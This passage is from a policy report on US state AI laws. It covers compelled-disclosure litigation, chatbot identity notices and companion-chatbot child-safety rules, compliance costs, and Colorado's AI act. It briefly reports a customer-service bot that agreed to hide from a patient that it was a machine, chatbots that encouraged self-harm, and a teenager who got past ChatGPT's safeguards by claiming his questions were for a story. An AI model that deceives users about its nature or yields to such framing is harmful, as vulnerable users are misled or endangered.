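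California's best argument is that disclosure is about the lightest regulation available. AB 2013 doesn't stop xAI from using any dataset, selling any model or criticizing the law, and it lets developers report the amount of data in ranges or estimates. xAI has already published a summary without apparent harm, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page about a brief the group signed in support of the law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds the free speech argument that people need information about AI systems to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

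At this level of detail, California seems to have the better case. xAI's case would be much stronger if the state demanded exact sources or the proportions of each in a developer's data. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28.

### What the case could mean for safety frameworks

How much the appeal matters for SB 53 depends mainly on which test the Ninth Circuit applies. If it applies strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Such a ruling would bind federal courts only in the western states, but judges elsewhere could follow it. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer they expect California to win. The Ninth Circuit could also simply agree that xAI's evidence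 was too thin, which would settle very little.

A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would be less dangerous to SB 53 than to AB 2013, because only SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

SB 53's duties also differ in how vulnerable they are to legal challenge. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts about a product. Frameworks and risk assessments involve more judgment, and two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 support different conclusions about whether a state can require them. In one, X Corp. challenged a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court blocked those reports but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A framework is fairly close to an existing policy, because the developer writes it and SB 53 sets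 no minimum standard for it.

The other decision is worse for SB 53. The court blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them "to opine on" harmful content. SB 53 similarly makes large developers assess catastrophic risk, a category the state defined, and summarize the results. Keeping the summaries confidential may not solve the problem, since the child-safety reports went to the state, not the public.

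California could answer that testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, unlike judging which online content is harmful, doesn't involve judging other people's speech. It could also point out that SB 53 leaves the conclusion to the developer, so a company that finds little risk can publish that finding. The Ninth Circuit has struck down mandatory cancer warnings where scientists disputed the danger, but SB 53 doesn't make developers warn anyone that their models are dangerous. These are good distinctions, though Sokhansanj and Arnold caution that courts are still changing the rules on compelled disclosure.

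They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For SB 53, this advice would favor asking developers which tests they ran, what scores the model got and which safeguards were active at release. Outsiders would also find those facts more useful than a general statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. But developers would probably object more strongly to publishing them, citing trade secrets and security.

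A state can also regulate what developers do. A requirement to run a safety test or secure a test environment governs conduct, so it is generally less open to a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to publish an assessment. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care might therefore have been safer from such a challenge than SB 53's much milder disclosure rules, although developers of open-weight models could have argued that publishing a model is itself speech.

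## Requiring chatbots to identify themselves and protect vulnerable users

A notice that a chatbot is a machine states a plain fact about a product, so it is probably one of the easiest disclosures for a state to defend in court. California first required such notices in 2019 to prevent deception, and since 2025 states have also used them to protect lonely or suicidal users. Officials can easily check whether a notice appears, but there is much less evidence that it protects anyone. California's newest law relies more on limiting what chatbots do with children.

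### From deceptive bots to companions

California's 2019 law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies only to sites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users, according to National Law Review. It has no private right of action, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the intent requirement to make violations harder to prove. A bot that posed as a human friend without trying to sell anything or influence a vote wouldn't break this law.

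A 2025 bill would have closed that gap by requiring every bot to identify itself before an interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a Bland AI customer service bot that agreed to hide from a dermatology patient that she was talking to a machine. The bill stalled in committee that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

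In 2024, Utah required most businesses to disclose their use of generative AI only if a customer asked, but required those in certain regulated industries to disclose it at the start, according to Alston & Bird. Disclosure on request mainly helps people who already suspect they are talking to a chatbot, since people who are fooled have no reason to ask.

Utah narrowed the law a year later. Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the change, told Route Fifty that the original had been too broad in hindsight (*Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that businesses now have to disclose AI use unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect sensitive information and involve significant medical, legal or financial decisions. A safe harbor protects companies that clearly disclose the AI at the start or throughout,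 so they have good reason to show everyone a notice rather than work out which conversations are high-risk.

Utah passed a separate law for mental-health chatbots. The chatbot must identify itself before a user first gets access, again when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The law also restricts advertising and the sharing of users' data. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine violators, but a supplier that follows a sufficiently detailed safety policy has a defense, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025).

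### How the companion laws work

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both address companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user.

New York and California define companion chatbots differently. New York's law covers systems that remember a user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. California's SB 243 covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A general-purpose product such as ChatGPT can fall under either definition, but a company could more easily avoid New York's by removing one feature, because that definition requires all three.

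| Law | When the notice must appear | Duty in a crisis | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, 2019 | When a bot would otherwise deceive someone to win a sale or a vote | None | Mainly public prosecutors, under the Unfair Competition Law |
| Utah general law, as narrowed in 2025 | When a customer asks, and in high-risk interactions | None | State consumer protection division |
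| Utah mental-health chatbot law, 2025 | Before first use, after seven days away, and when a user asks | No fixed protocol | State consumer protection division |
| New York companion law, 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, 2026 | When a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours | Follow a published protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer the user to crisis services | Anyone injured by a violation |

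New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a spoken or written notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The requirement applies to every user, including adults who already know this. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to give adults a notice that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would think it was. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies might show the notice anyway to avoid lawsuits. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break and must take reasonable steps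 to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Missing a notice is not grounds for a suit unless the user was injured as a result.

The three-hour interval is easy to program, but SB 243 doesn't define when a conversation stops being continuous. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes six times a day might never see the reminder, despite spending five hours with the chatbot.

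### The dispute over children's access

On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have gone much further. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, having sexual conversations, or flattering a child at the expense of accuracy or safety.

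Newsom shared the bill's aims, but he wrote in his veto message, included in California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. Technology trade groups similarly argued that a company would be liable even if its chatbot gave a child ordinary weight-loss advice without knowing that the child had an eating disorder.

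The wording "not foreseeably capable" supports their objection. If a chatbot sends children five million messages a day and encourages self-harm in one of every million, it sends five dangerous messages a day, and the company can foresee them. No current chatbot is reliable enough to rule out such messages, so a cautious company would probably block children from using its chatbot.

However, the bill might still have let children use some chatbots. It borrowed most of New York's definition of a companion, so a company could have offered children a homework assistant that didn't remember personal details or ask about their feelings. Supporters could also reasonably ask why a company should sell children a product it can't stop from encouraging suicide. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry campaign.

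The bill would have affected many teenagers, though estimates vary. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, reported that more than half of teenagers used AI companions regularly. A Minnesota attorney general's report put weekly use at 24 percent and daily use at 11 percent.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Common Sense Media and OpenAI then prepared competing ballot measures. OpenAI's largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new restrictions on what children could use, according to CalMatters (2026). In January 2026 the two groups merged their proposals into one constitutional amendment.

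Other child safety groups objected. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies shouldn't write their own rules. These concerns were especially serious for a constitutional amendment, because the legislature couldn't fix a mistake without going back to voters. The sponsors halted the effort, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

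Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, and the final Senate vote was 39 to 0. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) includes much of AB 1064's list of dangerous behavior and adds items such as expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. The main difference is that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the behavior, so a single bad message doesn't by itself make a chatbot illegal for children. They must also assess risks to children before release and take reasonable steps to reduce the ones they find.

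By default, children may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory off. Only a parent can change these settings. A company must determine users' ages or apply most of the protections to everyone, and it may exclude children altogether.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute gives companies a choice. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The choice has some merit, since an alert could endanger a child whose parent is abusive. But it also means that a company can comply without telling any parent until a child has died or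 been seriously hurt.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million, compared with at most $1 million for any violation of SB 53. Families can sue over actual harm, but they can no longer claim SB 243's $1,000 minimum for violations of the rules specific to minors.

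SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, presumably from January 1, 2027, when most new California laws take effect, but its replacements don't begin until July 1. During that time, no California law seems to require the three-hour reminder, though SB 243's suicide protocol and general notice remain in force.

### What telling people can change

A notice can help people who would otherwise mistake a bot for a human. The committee's analysis of AB 410 cites research by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues in which most of about 1,000 participants couldn't tell human social media posts from a bot's. But people who open Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, generally know they are talking to a chatbot.

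Notices can also affect trust. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as well as proficient salespeople when customers didn't know what it was, but disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80 percent. Customers thought the identified chatbot knew less and had less empathy. This is strong evidence that disclosure matters in a sales call from a stranger, but we can learn little from it about people who have chosen a chatbot as a friend.

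Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeated reminders may not weaken users' attachment to a chatbot and could even strengthen it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding in a companion makes people feel closer to it. A reminder could therefore encourage the behavior that builds attachment. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, also reports their concern that people may reveal intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

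*Too human and not human enough*, an earlier study by Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), shows that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is software. It analyzed 582 Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app, and found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs and emotions. People who post about their problems online aren't typical users, so the study can't show how common this is. It also didn't test reminders. The claim that an extra reminder makes people confide more is plausible but still needs an experiment.

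Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is self-harm. They argue that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel lonelier, and that some might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person's final message expressing that wish. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, told a Character.AI chatbot before he died in 2024 that he would come home to her. The New York Times reported that the app had displayed a notice above his chats that everything the characters said was made up. The notice evidently didn't prevent his death, but one case can't show whether such notices help or harm other users.

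A proper test would have to be very large. Suppose one user in 1,000 seriously harms themselves each year, and a better notice would reduce that by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot company could run such a trial, but few universities could. Smaller experiments could at least test the first step of the argument by measuring loneliness or distress immediately after a reminder.

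New York requires reminders for all adults, but California doesn't. Companies can easily vary these notices by state, unlike the training of a frontier model. Researchers could therefore compare adults in the two states if companies show them different notices and share the data.

Legislators could at least reconsider when reminders appear. A reminder on a three-hour timer could appear just as someone describes wanting to die. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should pause reminders. SB 1119 requires only that they appear "periodically", which lets companies choose better times but makes violations harder to prove.

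Crisis referrals have limits too. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Raine to contact a helpline, but that he learned to get around its safeguards by saying his questions were for a story. SB 243 also requires companies to prevent harmful content, which probably matters more than referrals in a case like his.

### What companies changed, and when

The most visible changes came before either companion law took effect.

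| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI |
| August 26, 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls and alerts about teenagers in acute distress |
| September 5, 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general warn OpenAI's board about deaths of young users |
| October 13, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 |
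| October 17, 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will bar users under 18 from its chatbots |
| November 5, 2025 | New York's law takes effect |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |

OpenAI's announcement came a week after the Raine family sued and six weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. The attorneys general issued their warning three days after the announcement, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). Character.AI had more reason to anticipate regulation, since New York's law was a week from taking effect, but neither New York nor California required it to exclude minors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes Character.AI's ban on minors and OpenAI's controls as responses to lawsuits.

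Private lawsuits therefore seem to have driven more of the early changes than the statutes did, though nobody can measure precisely how much each contributed. Both California bills were moving through the legislature that summer, and companies may have made voluntary changes in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The statutes could matter more later by keeping companies from dropping these protections. For example, OpenAI volunteered to alert parents, and SB 1119 requires either an alert or a direct connection to a crisis line.

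States have also relied on older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law in January 2026, the same month the company and Google agreed to settle several families' cases. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged AI companies to test their products for harmful flattery and be ready to recall dangerous ones. Several states are also suing OpenAI over its chatbot. The states' lawsuits can address what a chatbot told a child, whereas a claim under New York's companion law depends on the company's failure to provide a notice or crisis protocol.

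Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism. The lawsuits, the loss of young users, and competition from larger companies may each have contributed. The bankruptcy also raised a problem that the notice laws don't address. The California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company planned to sell private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected. In early December the company said a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. SB 1119 will ban the sale of children's chatbot data from July 2027, but it isn't clear that the ban covers the sale of a whole business in bankruptcy.

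### Checking a notice and measuring the harm

Neither New York nor California appears to have published an audit of whether chatbots show the required notices, or announced a penalty for a missing one. An audit wouldn't be difficult. An investigator could open an account as a 15-year-old, chat for just over three hours and record the screen. Testing ten products this way would take about 30 hours. New York City's hiring law was much harder to check, because outsiders couldn't tell which employers it covered.

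Testing a crisis protocol takes more skill. An investigator can type an explicit statement about suicide and see whether a referral appears, but real users may hint at their intentions over weeks. SB 1119 requires independent audits of how companies protect children, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many specialized companion apps.

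From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the numbers. These will be hard to interpret. Suppose 2,000 users of a chatbot express suicidal thoughts each year. If the company improves its detection rate from 50 to 90 percent, referrals rise from 1,000 to 1,800, even though no more users are in distress. If it stopped looking for warning signs, referrals would fall to zero and its product would appear safer.

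The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data and required the attorney general to publish yearly findings. The final text omits both provisions. California will know that companies have protocols, but it will have little information about whether fewer children are getting hurt.

Frontier laws have a similar weakness. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted its framework or a chatbot displays its notice, but neither shows that the product is safe. SB 1119 does more than SB 53 because it requires companies to reduce the risks they find. OpenAI's support and the unanimous Senate vote suggest that such a duty can pass in California when the victims are identifiable children. It may be harder to win the same support for a duty to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

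Legislators writing frontier AI laws could also learn from the problem with referral counts. If a state asks how often a safeguard blocked dangerous requests, it should also ask how many such requests testers made and how many got through.

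## Estimating what compliance costs

An AI law can cost a company money in four ways. The company has one-time setup costs, such as writing its first safety framework or adding a notice to its website. It has annual costs for updating documents, repeating assessments and answering officials. If several states have passed laws, it also has the cost of handling the differences between them. Finally, it may lose sales by delaying a product or withdrawing it from a state.

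Public bodies have estimated the first two costs, mostly for ordinary businesses that use software to make decisions about people. These estimates are forecasts, not records of actual spending, and they exclude the costs of differences between state laws and of delayed products.

There is even less evidence of what compliance costs frontier developers. SB 53 doesn't require them to report what they spend on it, and the bill's critics tended to describe the burden without quantifying it. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, said the bill's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add "a new layer of operational burdens". Neither his statement nor the other industry objections in States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) include a dollar figure.

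### What official estimates cover

Fiscal notes cover the state's costs, which can be tiny even when businesses face large ones. For SB 26-189, Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law, Colorado Legislative Council Staff put the state's cost at $56,286 in the first year and nothing in the second. The money pays for a lawyer to write the rules, at about four-tenths of a full-time position. Staff assumed that companies would obey the law and that the attorney general's office could handle the few extra complaints with its current employees.

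Even this small figure was unstable. According to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026), new information from the state's Department of Law cut the required appropriation from $100,403 to $46,190 within a day or so. (The $56,286 total also includes overheads such as employee insurance.)

California produced a much more ambitious estimate. Its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, wrote rules requiring businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess privacy risks, and give people certain rights over automated decision-making technology (ADMT), such as software that decides who gets a loan. The agency calculated how many businesses the rules would cover, how many hours each would need to comply, and what those hours would cost.

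The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the agency's rules would affect 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year after that. The rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) accounted for $835 million of the first-year cost, the middle of a range from $358 million to $1.4 billion.

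The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rules, and its estimates fell. The table combines figures from the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) with per-business costs from its final official form, the *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. All the figures cover the whole package of rules.

| | Original proposal | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
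| Direct cost to businesses over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Initial cost for a typical business | $7,045 to $122,666 | $6,058 to $65,312 |
| Yearly cost after that for a typical business | $26,015 | $20,431 |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

The ADMT rules changed most. They now apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. The agency estimated that 5,233 businesses would still be covered. The rules account for $448 million of the ten-year cost, or about $8,600 a year for each of those businesses. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the agency projected that narrowing the rules would cut their cost to businesses by 83 percent, and that its chair described them as "cut to the bone".

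Some of the savings in the wider package come only from a change in what the agency counts. The agency decided that businesses should already have been following a cybersecurity framework under existing law, so it stopped counting 30 percent of the audit hours for companies that had not been following one. This is a reasonable way to separate the cost of the new rules from that of older ones, but it doesn't reduce anyone's workload. The agency cut its estimate of audit hours by a further 25 percent because the revised rules require less, and it based that figure on its own "knowledge and expertise".

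CMC (2024), a critique commissioned by business, called the original estimate "seriously understated", partly because it covered too few companies. CMC also noted that the agency had counted only wages and payments to contractors, and had left out the effects of people and businesses changing their behavior. This is a good point, because if thousands of applicants opted out of automated decisions, for example, a company might have to hire people to decide their cases.

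The estimated benefits deserve even more caution. The agency weakened and delayed its rules, yet its estimate of their benefits rose by half. The new estimate starts a year later, which may explain part of the increase, but it is hard to see why milder rules would prevent so much more harm. The official form also lists an alternative, apparently a less strict one, at $7.8 billion, well above the $4.8 billion for the rules. Staff probably did not recalculate the alternative's figure after the revision.

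The agency's dollar estimate of benefits includes only prevented cybercrime, which it attributed to the audits and risk assessments. The total therefore can't show whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost. The agency expected those rules to give people more control over their information and reduce discrimination, but found no reliable way to estimate the dollar value of either benefit.

### An illustrative frontier developer

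As a hypothetical example, suppose a company assigns 20 people to SB 53's framework, reports and record-keeping, and each costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads. Compliance would cost $8 million a year, which is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.04 percent for one with $20 billion.

The $8 million may overstate what the law costs. If 15 of the 20 people would have done the same safety work anyway, the law adds $2 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue at the threshold. For a company that had never written a safety framework, most of the $8 million would be a cost of the law.

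The example also leaves out several costs. From 2028, developers covered by Illinois's law will have to pay an outside auditor. New York and Illinois can charge developers for oversight, and safety tests require computing power as well as staff. A company may also need outside lawyers, particularly if an attorney general questions it.

Delay could cost more than all of these. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If delaying a new model by a week cost the company 5 percent of that week's revenue, it would lose about $19 million, more than twice the yearly cost of the compliance team. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model a week later.

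But SB 53 gives developers few reasons to delay releasing a model. They don't need the state's permission, and they can include the required information in their usual system cards. A delay is most likely when a company's own framework requires a test or safeguard that isn't ready.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have reached far more companies than SB 53. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as whom to hire or insure. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to tell their customers about a system's risks. Users had to set up risk management programs, assess each system's impact, review the system every year and notify the people it affected. Proskauer's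 *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) called the requirements for employers "onerous".

When Polis signed the bill, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He later set up a working group to propose them. Legislators considered a revision in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

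Colorado struggled to estimate what the act would cost its own agencies. The first fiscal note set aside nothing for them, because most state systems followed rules that people had programmed and the act didn't clearly apply to those. Then software companies added generative AI to ordinary office products, and the state's technology office had to catalog and assess them. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that agencies disagreed about which systems the act covered. The court system, which decided that the act covered software that scores the risk posed by people on probation, asked for seven full-time positions to comply and received half of one.

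That range, from nothing to seven positions for one department, is probably the most useful cost evidence from SB 24-205. Much of the uncertainty came from not knowing what the law covered, and private companies using similar software would have had the same problem.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act violated free speech and other constitutional rights. It objected in particular that the act banned discrimination but exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the act would push companies to adjust their systems according to race and sex in order to avoid unequal results.

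The court never ruled on these arguments. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, and the April 27 order made the agreement binding. The magistrate judge approved the pause mainly to save everyone the expense of litigation, according to the full text in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. Developers must instead give their customers technical documentation, and users must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. People who get a bad result are entitled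 to an explanation within 30 days. They can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix the problem, if it can be fixed.

Even this law may not produce evidence about costs soon. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. As written, the order bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and none appeared on the docket by mid-November.

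The rules could also change the cost considerably. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies would have to name each source of personal data, including data brokers used by their suppliers. Companies would also have 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that the companies didn't hold themselves. Naming each source might cost a large company with many suppliers much more than naming categories of sources, as the Chamber prefers.

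Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost businesses, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The complaint is fair, since California produced an estimate, though a debatable one. The request for more time has some merit, because companies can't build a process around unfinished rules. But the court order already protects them from state enforcement for a while, and Weiser has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

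SB 24-205 therefore provides no evidence of what a yearly review or an impact assessment costs, because no company ever had to complete one under the act. Some companies surely spent money preparing, but others may have waited because the governor wanted the act changed. The act is much better evidence about drafting and politics. It shows that a broad definition can leave even state agencies unsure whether a law covers them. It also shows the risk of a long gap between signing a law and applying it, since opponents had two years to organize before anyone had benefited from the law and had a reason to defend it.

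Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025, which would also have required reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would discourage investment and burden small companies most. His concern was reasonable, since fixed compliance costs tend to hurt small companies more, but the veto means nobody can check how large the effect would have been. Neither Colorado nor Virginia ever tested a general duty of care in practice.

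### Whether the states have created a patchwork

Opponents of state regulation often argue that companies will face 50 different sets of rules. The R Street Institute is a think tank that favors limited government. Its column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of a "mish-mash of hurdles" and reports that states have introduced 1,000 AI-related bills. One of the institute's experts told Congress that state rules could prove "even more costly and confusing" than Europe's.

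The number of bills is weak evidence of compliance costs. Most bills never become law, and many concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Only three states have enacted frontier laws. California legislators introduced at least 31 AI bills in 2025, but the column calls most of the measures "manageable for the industry".

The column's better argument is that a constant threat of more legislation makes it hard for an industry to thrive, since companies have to track bills that might pass. That uncertainty does have a cost, because a company might build a compliance system for a law that the state then replaces, as Colorado did. But the same risk exists in any field where legislatures are active, and its cost is hard to separate from the cost of the laws themselves.

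In June 2025, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it would harm innovation and competitiveness without making the public much safer. New York eventually adopted a milder version, so NetChoice's objection can't be used to estimate the cost of the final law.

For frontier developers, the three state laws share the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and most duties. They differ mainly in the details of administration and compliance checks.

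| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed every year and after material changes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
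| Where incident reports go | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Local AI rules | Restricted by the act | Not addressed in the act | Restricted by the act |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a "de facto national compliance standard". This seems right for most compliance work, since a developer can write one framework that satisfies all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. It still has to file with three state bodies and track three sets of deadlines.

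The hypothetical developer would spend $24 million a year if it needed a separate 20-person team for each state. If this overlap let one team do the shared work, and each additional state required two more people, the developer would spend $9.6 million. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, although it leaves out the Illinois audit.

The laws could still diverge. New York's office can write regulations that require more, and three attorneys general might interpret the same words differently. Even then, developers would face a conflict only if one state required something another prohibited. If one state's rule is simply stricter, a company usually follows it everywhere.

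The patchwork argument is much stronger for automated decisions. California's ADMT rules and Colorado's SB 26-189 both start to apply on January 1, 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found large differences between them. California covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits. California's rules apply when software substantially replaces a human decision, while Colorado's can apply when it only guides or assists one.

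Suppose a large landlord in California and Colorado uses software to score apartment applicants. If a trained employee considers the score along with other information and has the authority to decide, California's ADMT rules don't apply, but Colorado's law probably does if the score affects the result. If the software decides alone, both apply. California requires a detailed notice in advance and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Colorado accepts a shorter advance notice but requires an explanation after a rejection and a chance to correct the data.

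The landlord therefore can't follow only the stricter state's law, as a frontier developer usually can, and has to combine the two. If Colorado's rules cost a business as much as California estimates its own ADMT rules do, the second state would add roughly $8,600 a year. The extra cost would be lower if one notice or one trained reviewer could serve both states, and higher if Colorado keeps its requirement that companies name every source of their data.

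## Judging whether the laws made AI development safer

SB 53 probably costs a large frontier developer a small share of its revenue, so even a modest gain in safety could justify it. But it is mainly a disclosure law, and disclosure prevents harm only indirectly. A developer publishes its commitments and test results, and outsiders read them and find problems. Pressure from customers, journalists or prosecutors then makes the developer change what it does, which prevents or reduces some harm.

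If each of these steps had an even chance of leading to the next, a published document would reduce harm about one time in 16. Harm could also fall without these steps, because a company that expects outsiders to read its framework may improve its practices before publishing anything, though it may also just promise less.

### The evidence for each step

It is easy to confirm whether developers have published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated theirs by June 2026. But all five had published one before SB 53 took effect.

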